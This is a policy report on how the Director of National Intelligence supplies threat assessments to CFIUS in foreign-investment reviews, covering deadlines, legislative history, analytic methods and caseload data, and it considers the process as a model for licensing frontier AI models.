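# Intelligence threat assessments in CFIUS reviews as a model for frontier AI licensing

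## What is CFIUS, and where does intelligence enter its reviews?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. Most deals go ahead. The Committee attaches binding conditions to some and sends a handful to the President, who alone can prohibit a deal. As part of the review, the Director of National Intelligence, who heads the US intelligence agencies, must analyze the threat that a deal poses and give the Committee the result. A government that licensed the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models would similarly need to know which foreign states or criminals were trying to obtain such a model, and for what purpose.

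President Gerald Ford set up the Committee by executive order in 1975. Congress has strengthened it three times since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026). In 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American companies with defense work, Congress put the review of foreign acquisitions into law. In 2007, after a company from the United Arab Emirates proposed to buy the commercial operations of six US ports, Congress wrote the Committee itself into statute. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended the Committee's authority to some minority stakes and some real estate in ports or near military bases.

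The Secretary of the Treasury chairs the Committee. The other eight voting members are the heads of the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, the US Trade Representative, and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are nonvoting members. Treasury officials told GAO for *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) that Treasury, as chair, collects information from the companies, circulates it to the member agencies and keeps each case to the legal timetable. Treasury generally runs each case with at least one other agency that knows the business in question, known in law as the lead agency.

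The Committee can review only a "covered transaction", as defined in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. A deal without a foreign party doesn't qualify, even if the business is sensitive. The term mainly covers any merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreign person (which includes a foreign company) control of a US business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the holder uses it. The term also covers smaller investments in businesses that deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or the sensitive personal data of US citizens. These investments count only if they give the investor access to nonpublic technical information, a seat or observer role on the board, or a part in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. Some purchases and leases of real estate also count, if the property is in an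 airport or seaport, will function as part of one, or is close to a military base or another sensitive government site. So do changes in an existing investor's rights that would produce this kind of control or access, and deals that the parties have structured to escape review.

### Notices, declarations and the clock

A case usually starts when the parties file a notice or a declaration, and most filings are voluntary. A notice is the full filing, with a detailed account of both companies, the people behind the buyer and the structure of the deal. A declaration is a short form that should generally be no longer than five pages, according to CFIUS's guidance to companies.

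The Committee has 30 days to answer a declaration. It can clear the deal, request a full notice, start a review on its own authority, or tell the parties that it has too little information to reach a conclusion. In the last case, the parties may file a notice if they want a definite answer. Of the 140 declarations it assessed in 2025, the Committee cleared 92 and requested notices for 36.

Parties must file for two kinds of deal. The first is certain investments in businesses that make or develop critical technologies. The second is deals that would give a foreign government a substantial interest in a business handling critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data. Other investors file because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", which means the government will not reopen the deal unless, for instance, the parties misstated something material or broke the conditions of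 clearance. If nobody files, the deal stays open to review indefinitely, and the President can order the buyer to sell years later.

The Committee has 45 days to review a notice after the chair accepts it as complete. It then investigates for up to 45 more days if the review has found a threat to national security that remains unresolved, or if the lead agency recommends an investigation and the Committee agrees. It also investigates deals that would give a foreign government control of a US business, and some that would put critical infrastructure under foreign control, unless the Treasury and the lead agency jointly determine that the deal poses no danger to national security.

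The chair can extend an investigation once, by 15 days, in "extraordinary circumstances". The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) limits these to a force majeure event (a disruption outside anyone's control) and cases where protecting national security requires the extra time. The head of a lead agency has to sign a written request. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FAQs on Updates to Part 800* says the extension is not intended for routine use. If the case goes to the President, he has 15 days to announce a decision.

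The numbers for 2025 come from the annual report that CFIUS sent to Congress in August 2026.

| Stage of a notice | Time allowed | Cases in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | 207 |
| Investigation | up to 45 more days | 114 |
| Extension | 15 days, once | 8 |
| President's decision | 15 days | 2 |

These periods add up to 120 days, but a hard case can last longer. With the Committee's approval, the parties may withdraw a notice and file a new one, which starts another 45-day review. Parties withdrew 61 of the 207 notices from 2025 and filed again in 51 of those cases. Deadlines also pause during a lapse in government funding, such as the one from October 1 to November 12, 2025. The Director's threat analysis is due 30 days after the chair accepts the notice, so it should reach the Committee during the first review.

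A completed case has one of three outcomes. The most common is clearance, in which the Committee closes the case because it finds no unresolved national security concern or finds that other laws adequately address the concern. In 2025 the Committee cleared 67 percent of all covered transactions within the 30 days allowed for a declaration or the first 45 days for a notice, not counting days lost to funding lapses.

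The Committee can also clear a deal subject to a mitigation agreement, which sets binding conditions that the parties accept. For example, it might require the American company to restrict who can log in to certain information systems. The Committee may use such conditions only if it determines that they resolve the concern, and it must consider whether they are likely to work and whether officials can verify and enforce them. It closed 15 notices from 2025 with an agreement or order of this kind. Older agreements stay in force, and the Committee was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

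If no conditions would be enough, the Committee can refer the deal to the President. The President can block it only if he finds credible evidence that the foreign buyer might act in ways that threaten to impair national security, and judges that other laws do not give him adequate power to deal with the problem. Presidents have prohibited only 11 transactions since 1990, and two of those orders never took effect. That number understates the Committee's influence, because companies can abandon a deal when they learn that it is likely to be refused. Parties abandoned ten notified deals in 2025, some for commercial reasons and others because the Committee saw no workable conditions or proposed ones the parties would not accept.

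### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Before it suspends a deal, imposes conditions or refers a case to the President, the Committee must carry out what the law calls a risk-based analysis. The analysis has three parts, and CFIUS sets out the official definitions in its published risk framework:

- Threat is a function of a foreign person's intent and capability to take action that impairs US national security.
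- Vulnerabilities are the extent to which the nature of the US business leaves national security open to impairment.
- Consequences are the effects on national security that could reasonably follow if the threat actor exploited those vulnerabilities.

The definitions contain no formula for combining the three, so the Committee has to weigh them by judgment.

The US intelligence community assesses the threat in a CFIUS review. The community consists of the agencies that collect and analyze intelligence, including the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Each has its own sources and specialists. The Director of National Intelligence heads the community and, for a CFIUS case, must seek the views of every agency with something relevant to contribute and combine them into one analysis.

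The U.S. Code assigns the threat analysis to the Director but does not name anyone to assess vulnerability or consequence. It makes the Committee responsible for the analysis as a whole, and any member who believes that a deal poses an unresolved concern must recommend a remedy and propose or contribute to the analysis behind it. In effect, this leaves vulnerability and consequence to the member agencies, which know the industries and depend on some of the companies.

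Suppose a foreign investment fund offers to buy an Ohio company that makes infrared lenses for the Army's night-vision goggles. Intelligence analysts would assess the fund's intent and capability. They might find that a foreign defense ministry put up most of the fund's money, that a lens maker the fund bought in another country soon sent its designs to a military laboratory, and that the laboratory has the engineers to copy them. The Committee would turn to the Department of Defense to assess the Ohio company's vulnerability. Defense officials would know that only one other supplier makes the lens and that anyone on the company's engineering staff can open the design files. They could also estimate the consequences of the sale. A rival army might match American night vision within a few years, or the US Army might wait two years for lenses if the new owner shut the plant.

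If a pension fund from a close ally, with no such record, bid for the same company, the factory would be as exposed as before but the threat would be slight, and the Committee would probably clear the deal. If the suspect fund instead bid for a chain of bakeries, the analysts' findings about the fund would still stand, but the Committee would have very little to protect. A finding of grave threat therefore does not settle a case. In the original deal, the voting members, not the analysts, would decide what to do. They might allow the sale if the fund's people never get access to the design files, or they might conclude that nobody could police such a condition and send the case to the President.

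### What an AI license would be

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. An AI license would be government permission that a developer needed before training, releasing or widely deploying such a model. The United States has no general federal license of this kind, even after the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI. Export rules can require a license to send particular technology abroad, but a company needs no general permission to build a frontier model in the United States and offer it to American customers.

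CFIUS has no general power to decide whether an AI company may release a model. It reviews investments, and it considers AI when a foreign investor seeks a stake in a company that works on it. It encourages parties to say in their filings whether the American business does AI research, even if the business has nothing to sell yet.

Most foreign investors may complete a deal without asking the Committee, and the government needs a reason to intervene. Under a licensing system, an AI developer would instead have to wait for approval, so a slow or inconclusive intelligence analysis could delay a product that nobody had shown to be dangerous. How much that mattered would depend on the system's design, particularly on what happened when a deadline passed without a decision.

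Officials deciding whether to license a model would presumably have results from capability evaluations, which test what the model can do. These might show that it can find and exploit flaws in power grid software. The same test would not show whether a foreign intelligence service was planning to use it for that purpose, or whether a criminal group already had something as good. Some of that information may exist only in classified reporting. CFIUS has an established process in which an official who has no vote provides such reporting, on a deadline, for a decision about a private company. But its analysts start with a named foreign buyer, and an American developer applying for a license might have no foreign partner. Could a body that licensed frontier models receive intelligence the way CFIUS does?

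## What must the Director of National Intelligence deliver in each case, and by when?

50 U.S.C. 4565(b)(4) sets out what the Director of National Intelligence must deliver to CFIUS. It provides for a threat analysis and, in some cases, a shorter product. It also sets duties for when a deal goes to investigation, when officials are policing a mitigation agreement, and when the case closes.

### The full threat assessment

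The Director's main duty is to "expeditiously carry out a thorough analysis of any threat" that a covered transaction poses to national security. Officials call this analysis a National Security Threat Assessment, or threat assessment. The duty applies whatever the deal's size or the buyer's country, so the Director must assess a Canadian pension fund as well as a Chinese state-owned company. The law does not define "thorough" or prescribe a format. When a buyer has a complicated chain of owners, the Director may have to choose between thoroughness and speed.

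The analysis must identify "any recognized gaps" in the collection of relevant intelligence, meaning relevant facts that the agencies know they have not found out. In the case of the foreign fund that wanted to buy the Ohio maker of night-vision lenses, analysts might know that a foreign defense ministry supplied most of the fund's money but not know who supplied the rest. If the assessment left out the other investors, a Treasury official might assume that the analysts had checked them and found no problem. If the assessment identifies the gap, the Committee can ask the fund who the other investors are. The duty covers only gaps that the agencies recognize, so an assessment can meet it and still miss questions that nobody thought to ask.

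The Director must also "seek and incorporate" the views of all "affected or appropriate" intelligence agencies. For example, if the Director's staff assessed a buyer under FBI investigation without consulting the FBI, the assessment would not meet that requirement. The paragraph has no rule for disagreements among the agencies. It protects the independence of the analysis, denies the Director a vote, and allows a separate report on how a deal would affect intelligence operations.

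### The 30-day deadline

The Director has 30 days from the acceptance of a notice to deliver the full analysis. If the Committee accepted the fund's notice on Monday, March 1, 2027, the timetable would look like this:

| Date | Day of the review | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 1 | The Committee accepts the notice and the review begins |
| March 31 | 31 | Last day for the Director's analysis |
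| April 14 | 45 | Last day of the review |

An analysis that arrived on March 31 would leave the Committee 14 days, ten of them working days, to read it, combine it with the Defense Department's work on vulnerability and consequence, and decide whether to clear the deal. That might be enough if the analysts had found no threat. If they had found a serious one, the Committee would have little time to negotiate conditions with the fund and would probably need the further 45 days of an investigation.

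The Director can ease the problem by starting work before the Committee accepts the notice, which the law allows at any time, subject to other applicable law. Companies often give the Committee information before they file formally. *National Security Foreign Investment Reform and Strengthened Transparency Act of 2007* (2007), a House Financial Services Committee report on a bill to reform CFIUS, described this practice as common even then. Parties now have an added reason to submit a draft, because the Committee must comment on it within ten business days if they stipulate that their deal is a covered transaction. If the fund had submitted a draft on February 1 and the Treasury had passed it on at once, the analysts would have had eight weeks before their deadline instead of four.

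The paragraph sets no penalty for a late analysis, and a delay does not pause the Committee's review period. The Director may supplement or amend the analysis after delivering it, either on the Director's own judgment or at the Committee's request. An analysis delivered on day 30 might therefore be incomplete and be supplemented during the last two weeks of the review.

### Basic threat information

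The Director may provide "basic information" about the threat, in place of the full analysis, in any of three situations:

- The deal is a purchase, lease or concession of real estate that falls under CFIUS, such as land close to a military base.
- The Director has completed a full analysis of every foreign party to the deal within the 12 months before the review or investigation.
- The deal meets other criteria that the Committee and the Director have agreed on.

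The 12-month rule spares analysts from repeating recent work on a frequent buyer. If the Director completed the analysis of the fund on March 31, 2027, and the fund bid for a maker of drone parts that September, basic information would be enough. The rule requires a recent analysis of each foreign party, so it would no longer apply if a second foreign investor joined the bid and the Director had not analyzed that investor in the past year. Only a full analysis restarts the 12 months, so if the fund made a third bid in May 2028, the Director would have to give the Committee a new one, unless the deal qualified for basic information on one of the other grounds.

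The rule can also apply when parties withdraw and refile a notice, since the second notice usually involves the same buyer. If the Director finished the analysis for the first notice, the law would require only basic information for the second.

A recent analysis of the buyer may still miss something about the new deal. The ministry behind the fund might have a strong interest in infrared lenses but none in a hotel chain. An analyst who had cleared the fund as a hotel owner would have had little reason to look into its links with a military laboratory. Even then, the law permits the shorter product, but the Director may still do the full analysis.

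When the Committee accepts basic information, it gives up several guarantees that come with the full analysis: the duty to name collection gaps, the duty to incorporate other agencies' views, the 30-day deadline and delivery to Congress. The paragraph does not extend any of these to basic information or specify how much detail that information must contain. For a repeat buyer the loss may be small, since the Committee already has an analysis less than a year old. A first-time buyer of land beside an air base is a harder case, because the Director may provide only basic information even if no earlier analysis exists.

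### Declarations

The Director's duty to analyze "any covered transaction" applies to deals that reach the Committee through a declaration, the short form of filing. The deadline for these deals is less clear, because the Director's 30 days run from the acceptance of a notice, and the law treats a declaration as an alternative to a notice. The statutory paragraph gives no other delivery date. If the Director took 30 days over a declaration, the analysis would arrive on the day the Committee's answer was due.

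To be useful, then, the threat information has to reach the Committee sooner than the law requires for a notice, and it is up to the Committee and the Director to arrange the date. They could also use their power to agree on criteria for basic information and decide that it is enough for some or all declarations. The law does not require them to do either.

A Senate Banking Committee draft of the 2018 act would only have required CFIUS to "endeavor" to answer a declaration within 30 days. The final act made the 30 days a firm limit but set no matching deadline for the Director. Since January 2021, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, CFIUS has also had to send Congress a certified notice for deals it clears on a declaration. The Treasury and the lead agency must state in that notice that no national security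 concerns remain unresolved, so officials may have to vouch for a deal a month after first hearing of it.

If the threat information on a declaration is late or lacks detail, the Committee can ask the parties to file a full notice. The Director's 30 days begin once the Committee accepts that notice. The declaration process works as a quick screen, and an unfinished analysis delays the parties but doesn't force the Committee to clear the deal.

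The Director's deadline is also unclear when the Committee starts a review itself, for example after discovering a deal that nobody reported. The 45-day review runs from the day the Committee opens it. The Director must still analyze the threat, but there is no accepted notice from which to count the 30 days.

### Duties after delivery

If the Committee opens an investigation, the Director must ensure that the intelligence agencies keep collecting and analyzing information and pass anything relevant to the Committee. This makes the list of collection gaps more useful. In the lens case, the agencies could spend the 45 days of the investigation trying to identify the fund's unknown investors. They might not succeed in that time, since new intelligence sources can take far longer to develop.

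After the Committee approves a deal with a mitigation agreement, the lead agency can ask the Director to update the analysis, and the Director must do so. The chair and the lead agency have to review these agreements periodically and end or amend any that the threat no longer justifies. If the foreign ministry sold its share of the fund in 2030, an updated analysis could support looser conditions at the lens factory. If the ministry instead took full control, the update would give the Defense Department reason to watch the factory more closely. The law sets no schedule for updates, so if the lead agency never asks for one, officials may still be relying on the 2027 analysis years later. The Director has no duty to update the analysis of a deal that the Committee cleared without an agreement.

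When the case closes, CFIUS must send the full analysis to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. The analysis arrives after the decision, so members of Congress can't use it to influence the case, but they can compare it with other assessments and question the Director about its quality. The certified notices and reports describing CFIUS's actions go to congressional leaders, the committees that oversee banking and finance, and those that oversee the lead agency. The Senate Banking Committee's 2018 draft would have added the intelligence committees to that list, but the final act did not.

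### How Congress arrived at these duties

Before 2007, no law required an intelligence analysis of each foreign takeover. The 1988 statute gave the government 30 days to decide whether to investigate a deal and another 45 days to finish the investigation. Intelligence agencies contributed, but not reliably. In January 2005, GAO analysts told Senate staff that such support was "problematic to secure" and that the CIA's involvement was not always timely, according to the Senate Banking Committee's report on its own reform bill, *Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2006* (2006).

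The agencies that depended on this intelligence complained mainly about time. The Department of Justice told GAO that it needed timely and fully vetted input from the intelligence community and that any extension would help. Defense officials said they really had only 23 days of the 30-day review, because CFIUS guidelines required members to raise concerns by the 23rd day. Companies saw investigations as a bad sign, and CFIUS was reluctant to open them. It investigated only 8 of the 470 cases in the period GAO studied. To gain time, CFIUS encouraged companies to withdraw their filings. In the Senate Banking Committee's own inquiry, the agencies' only specific request was for an option to extend the review when they needed longer to collect and analyze intelligence.

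The proposed sale of port operations to Dubai Ports World in 2006 gave Congress a political reason to act. Most of the criticism concerned failings other than intelligence, such as the lack of a full investigation and senior officials not knowing about the deal, and the complaint about intelligence predated the deal. Congressional Research Service (2006) described one Senate bill that would have added the Director to CFIUS and created an intelligence subcommittee inside it.

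Of the two main bills, the Senate's required an intelligence review of every deal within 15 days of the start of the review. Its sponsors wanted every member of CFIUS to have "at least preliminary intelligence support" and would have let agencies extend the review by up to 30 days for hard cases. The House bill set no fixed deadline and required only that the Director have "adequate time".

The House Financial Services Committee said that complex cases might need more time, while the Director could quickly assess private buyers from close allies, particularly those whose deals CFIUS had often approved. The 12-month rule that Congress added in 2018 follows much the same reasoning. The House bill would also have required the Director to ask two Treasury offices about sanctions and financial crime. It would have forced an investigation if the Director identified "particularly complex intelligence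 concerns" and the Committee could not agree on how to address them.

Both chambers passed their bills on July 26, 2006, but the session ended before they could reconcile them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exon-Florio Foreign Investment Provision*. The House passed its version again in February 2007, and Congress's *Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007* (FINSA) became law that July. FINSA kept the House's phrase "thorough analysis of any threat" and, as the Senate had wanted, set a fixed deadline, though its 20-day limit was in neither earlier bill. It dropped the Treasury inquiries and the automatic investigation.

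| Version | Analysis due | First review | Days left if the analysis came on the last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, 2006 | 15 days | 30 days, with a possible extension | about 14 |
| House bill, 2007 | "adequate time" | 30 days | no fixed number |
| 2007 act | 20 days | 30 days | 9 |
| 2018 act | 30 days | 45 days | 14 |

Under the 2007 timetable, members would have had only two or three days to respond to an analysis that arrived on the deadline if the Committee had kept its old rule about the 23rd day. In a Senate exchange that appears in Vote Smart's *Foreign Investment And National Security Act of 2007*, Senator Larry Craig said he believed the agencies were doing little or no economic analysis of this kind. His impression fits what GAO had told Senate staff two years earlier.

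The 2007 text, preserved in an older edition of the U.S. Code, already required the Director to consult other agencies and to keep collecting intelligence during an investigation, and it allowed the Director to start early. It did not require the Director to name collection gaps, update an analysis or follow up with Congress, and it did not provide for a short form of the analysis. Section 1712 of the *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* (FIRRMA) added all four provisions. It also extended the Director's deadline from 20 days to 30. Another section of the act lengthened the review from 30 days to 45, so the Committee now has 15 days after the Director's deadline instead of 10.

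The act does not explain the individual changes to the Director's duties, but its opening findings suggest that workload was one reason. They cite GAO figures showing that the number of transactions CFIUS reviewed grew by 55 percent from 2011 to 2016, while the staff assigned to them grew by 11 percent. Those figures cover CFIUS staff in the member agencies, not intelligence analysts. Still, each new case required an analysis, and the 2018 act was about to add many more cases by widening the Committee's authority. A short form for land deals and repeat buyers would have saved analysts time as their caseload grew.

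Congress again declined to give the analysis any automatic effect on a case. Under the Senate Banking Committee draft, an official at the level of assistant secretary or above would have had to sign the certificate to Congress if the Director had assessed a deal as "more likely than not" to threaten national security. A less senior official could have signed for other deals. The draft also required CFIUS to take the Director's analysis into account when it assessed the threat. The final act applied the assistant-secretary rule to every deal. It requires the Director to deliver an analysis and CFIUS to assess the threat, but it does not expressly require CFIUS to use the analysis in its assessment.

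Congress has not amended the paragraph on the Director's duties since August 2018. The January 2021 law changed only the neighboring provisions on certified notices and reports to Congress. The U.S. Code lists no later amendments to section 4565 through Public Law 119-73, passed by the Congress that began in January 2025.

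## How do the intelligence agencies write an assessment, and how good are the results?

The law requires the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the threat from each deal but does not prescribe a method. The main public account of the method is Intelligence Community Directive 211, *Intelligence Community Support to the Committee on Foreign Investment*, from the Director's office (ODNI). The directive replaced memoranda from 2006 and 2013. The released copy omits some passages and shows no signing date. It cites an internal document from 2021, so it can't be older than that, and its file name includes "09-04-22", which suggests 2022.

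### From notice to delivery

Suppose again that the Committee accepts the foreign fund's notice for the Ohio lens maker on March 1, 2027, so the Director's analysis is due by March 31. The Director's office assigns the case to its Investment Security Group (ISG). ODNI's directive makes the ISG the intelligence community's "single interface" for developing, coordinating and providing threat assessments to CFIUS. A Treasury official with a question about the fund can so ask one office, instead of asking the CIA, the NSA and the FBI separately and reconciling their answers.

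The ISG works under an office the directive calls the EFX, which manages intelligence on economic security and finance across the community. The EFX writes the strategy that guides collection and analysis on foreign investment. The Deputy Director for Mission Integration, who sits above the EFX, is responsible for the whole system and must report periodically to the Director on how well the agencies support CFIUS.

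The ISG depends on the other agencies for much of its information. Each agency's head must designate officers to handle CFIUS matters and tell the ISG who they are. In the lens case, the ISG might ask the NSA's officers whether intercepted messages mention the fund, the CIA's officers what they know about the foreign military laboratory, and the FBI's officers whether the fund's American employees have come up in an investigation. The agencies must give this work priority, but the released text sets no deadline for their replies. The ISG has to incorporate all their contributions within the Director's 30 days.

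Analysts can save time by using earlier work. The directive requires the agencies to record and share their CFIUS work in secure databases, including one managed by ODNI that holds all the community's assessments for CFIUS. If the fund had bid for another American company in 2025, analysts might have found most of its owners already traced in the earlier assessment.

The analysts could also draw on two other sources. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which studies foreign spying against the United States, must consider foreign investment in its risk assessments and share the results with the EFX as needed. The center might know, for example, that foreign agents had been approaching engineers at several infrared companies. The agencies must also tell the EFX, as far as practical, how foreign partners have responded to risky investments in their own countries. If an allied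 government had refused to let the fund buy a lens maker, the analysts would want to know why.

The agencies have to collect most of this information before the notice arrives, because 30 days is rarely enough to recruit a source inside a foreign ministry. ODNI's directive therefore places foreign investment within the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, the government's system for deciding which subjects its agencies should focus on. Within foreign investment, agencies must concentrate on critical technologies and critical infrastructure, so they are more likely to have useful reporting on a fund that buys optics companies than on one that buys farmland, although farmland can also pose a security risk if it is beside an air base.

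The assessment must meet the standards in Directive 203, which governs analysis across the intelligence community. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate reported facts from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider other explanations. In the lens case, an analyst would have to distinguish a report that designs had reached the laboratory from an inference that the fund had sent them, because a former employee might have sold them without the fund's knowledge. Once the agencies have coordinated the text, the EFX issues it and the Director's office delivers it to the Committee.

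The Committee starts its own work while ODNI prepares the threat assessment. Treasury officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the Committee typically took the first 10 to 12 days of a review to determine whether it had authority over the deal (*Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, 2018). ODNI worked on the assessment during those same days. Analysts could therefore work for more than a week on a deal that turned out to be outside the Committee's authority, but waiting for the Committee to decide would have used up half of the 20 days they then had.

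### What an assessment judges

The agencies mainly judge the foreign party's intent and capability to harm national security, and a buyer may have one without the other. A ministry that wanted the lens designs but had nobody able to use them would pose a smaller threat, though that could change if it hired someone with the skills.

Analysts first have to establish who the buyer is. Officials told GAO that complicated deal structures had made it harder to identify who ultimately owned and controlled a company, and that in some countries it was difficult to tell private control from state control. Loans, joint ventures and nondisclosure agreements could also create "indirect threats" from people who did not appear to be buying anything. In the lens case, a state bank that had lent the fund a large sum might have more influence over it than a minority shareholder.

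An intelligence judgment usually states how likely something is to be true or to happen, and how confident the analysts are in that judgment. They usually rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their evidence and reasoning. Analysts might judge it likely that the ministry would order the fund to hand over the designs, but have low confidence because the judgment rests on one source with secondhand knowledge. The Committee would misunderstand the warning if it read "low confidence" as "low threat".

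The public version of CFIUS's annual report for 2025 contains one example of this language. The intelligence community judges that foreign governments are "extremely likely" to use a range of methods to obtain critical US technologies. This judgment gives a likelihood but no confidence level. It is far more general than an assessment of one buyer, because it would be true even if most foreign investors were harmless.

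A low threat finding makes clearance more likely, but CFIUS must also assess vulnerability and consequence before it acts. A buyer can cause harm without hostile intent. Suppose a lens company from a close ally bids for the Ohio factory and plans to move production to its own country to save money. Analysts might find no sign that it wants to hurt the US Army. Defense officials would still worry about losing one of only two suppliers, and might ask the company to promise to keep the Ohio plant open for several years.

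An honest buyer may also have poor security and keep the lens designs on a network that a hostile intelligence service has already broken into. A finding of low threat may mean only that the agencies have little information about the investor.

### Deals that nobody reported

Intelligence agencies also help CFIUS find deals that the parties never filed. ODNI's directive puts the FBI in charge of this work, with support from the EFX and other agencies. If the counterintelligence center learns of such a deal, it must notify CFIUS, the EFX and the FBI. The FBI had already started a working group in 2010, later named Project Iceberg, to identify and understand counterintelligence threats from unreported foreign investments. Officials told GAO that the group met monthly and invited intelligence agencies and CFIUS members.

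The main difficulty is the number of deals. One agency examined 2,683 potential cases in 2016, about 38 percent more than in 2014. CFIUS identified thousands in 2025, from sources including classified reporting, public tips, news stories and commercial databases. It investigated 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. Officials told GAO that they often learned of such deals from public sources after the sale had closed. By then the new owner may already have copied sensitive files, so even an excellent assessment may come too late.

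### Caseload and staff

CFIUS publishes its caseload every year. The table combines its figures for notices and declarations since 2021.

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Investigations | Notices withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 272 | 164 | 130 | 74 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 163 | 88 |
| 2023 | 233 | 109 | 128 | 57 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 116 | 49 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 114 | 61 |

The 347 filings in 2025 were about a fifth below the 2022 peak of 440, but still more than one for every working day. The total doesn't show how much analysis each case needed. An official at one member agency told GAO that about six of its employees worked on a simpler case and up to 15 on a case with complicated technology. The workload for intelligence analysts probably varies in a similar way. A British pension fund that has filed several times may need little new work, while a buyer with owners in four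 countries may need all 30 days.

Refilings also inflate the count. Parties withdrew and refiled 37 notices within 2025, and seven of that year's notices concerned real estate. For both groups, the Director could generally have used basic threat information instead of full assessments. Always doing so would have left roughly 160 notices, some from other buyers that analysts had already assessed within the past year. CFIUS does not publish the number of full assessments, so it could be higher or lower than 160.

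Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33. When CFIUS counted each deal only once, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ranked higher. This suggests that Chinese investors refiled unusually often.

More public data exists on the staff who receive the assessments than on the staff who write them. For its study of staffing from 2011 to 2016, GAO asked the nine voting agencies how many employees spent more than half their time on CFIUS. That count excluded ODNI and the specialists who helped occasionally. The Treasury's CFIUS program had 88 full-time-equivalent employees in fiscal 2023, according to MLex (2026), and the Biden administration's last budget request would have raised that to 122. These figures don't show how many analysts work in the ISG or how many cases each one handles.

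There is more evidence of strain at the Department of Defense, whose officials assess vulnerability in cases like that of the lens maker. The department helped lead 99 cases in 2017, about 57 percent more than in 2012. GAO found that staffing had not kept pace and that the department reviewed deals inconsistently, according to BloombergQuint's *Pentagon Should Boost CFIUS Foreign Investment Reviews, GAO Says* (2018). A thorough threat assessment is less useful if the officials who receive it have no time to study the factory. GAO was still reporting staffing problems in 2024, when it found that the agencies had not coordinated on the staff needed to monitor mitigation agreements.

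The Treasury has recently tried to reduce the work that must be done during the review. A pilot program that began in 2025 collects detailed information from some foreign investors before they file. The Treasury also set up an Office of Research and Analysis that year, with scientists, engineers and data specialists to help investigate deals. If the Treasury passes the pilot program's information to the ISG, analysts could check an investor's owners before the 30 days begin. But a friendly investor has more reason to volunteer such details than one with something to hide.

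### Are the assessments on time, useful and accurate?

CFIUS does not publish the dates on which it receives threat assessments, so outsiders can't count the late ones and can see only how long whole cases take. Not counting days lost to funding lapses, the median notice that closed during the first review in 2025 took 45 days, the full time allowed. The median case that went to investigation took 91 days. These figures show that the Committee generally used all the time it had, but not whether it was waiting for the Director, the companies or its own members.

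Most member agencies told GAO that since the 2007 reforms they could almost always complete their reviews on time. They blamed the exceptions on complex issues or missing information from companies, among other things. A Treasury official agreed that the Committee was almost always on time, but counted as on time the cases in which the parties had withdrawn and refiled to gain more time, so the Committee can meet every formal deadline even when a hard case runs for months. A few of the former officials and other outside experts GAO interviewed thought CFIUS could benefit from more time to understand complex deals.

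Delays increased in 2025. CFIUS extended eight investigations that year, compared with two in 2024 and one in 2023, according to Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). The share of notices that parties withdrew and refiled rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 25 percent in 2025. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) says the increases probably reflect the long government shutdown in late 2025. CFIUS also reports "considerable staffing shortages" and a backlog after the funding lapses. The increase in delays is therefore weak evidence that the intelligence agencies became slower.

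It is also hard to measure how much the assessments influence decisions. Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the Committee's review as "informed by" the Director's analysis. Freshfields, a law firm that advises companies on CFIUS, goes somewhat further and describes the threat information as the starting point for the Committee's decision. That seems plausible, since members need some view of the buyer before they can decide what conditions to impose. But published outcomes don't isolate the effect of the intelligence. In most of the 61 withdrawals from 2025, the parties acted after CFIUS told them the deal posed a national security risk. That risk might have come mainly from the buyer's record or from the factory's importance.

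The largest unknown is how accurate the assessments are. Neither GAO's 2018 review nor CFIUS's annual reports test whether past assessments were right. According to Inside Defense, the Defense Department's inspector general issued a report in June 2014 on how officials determined relevant threat information and relayed it to CFIUS, but an efficient process can still produce wrong judgments.

Because the assessments are secret, the public cannot know how often analysts find a serious threat, how often the agencies disagree, how many collection gaps they later fill, or how often the Committee clears a deal despite a worrying assessment. Even broad conclusions can remain classified. The intelligence community looked for signs of a coordinated strategy in 166 filings from 2025 in which foreigners sought to acquire US companies with critical technologies. CFIUS said in its public report that it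 could not give a meaningful unclassified summary of the findings.

Declassifying everything would not fully solve the problem. If the President blocks the purchase, nobody will learn whether the fund would have sent the lens designs abroad. If CFIUS allows the sale on strict conditions and no designs leak, the analysts may have overstated the threat or the conditions may have worked. The best test would be to compare the assessments with what happened after deals that CFIUS cleared without conditions, particularly those where investigators later caught the new owner spying. That test would still miss owners who spied without getting caught.

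### The Dubai Ports World case

The Dubai Ports World deal, which helped prompt the 2007 reforms, is one of the few CFIUS cases in which some of the intelligence is public. In late 2005 the company, owned by the government of Dubai, was buying P&O, a British firm with commercial operations at six American ports. The Committee cleared the purchase in January 2006 after a 30-day review, without opening an investigation.

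During the review, in December 2005, Coast Guard intelligence officers wrote that gaps in what the government knew kept them from making an overall assessment of whether the two companies' assets might support terrorist operations. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, made the passage public in late February 2006. The Coast Guard replied that other agencies had later answered its questions and that its full assessment found no significant threat to American ports from the purchase itself.

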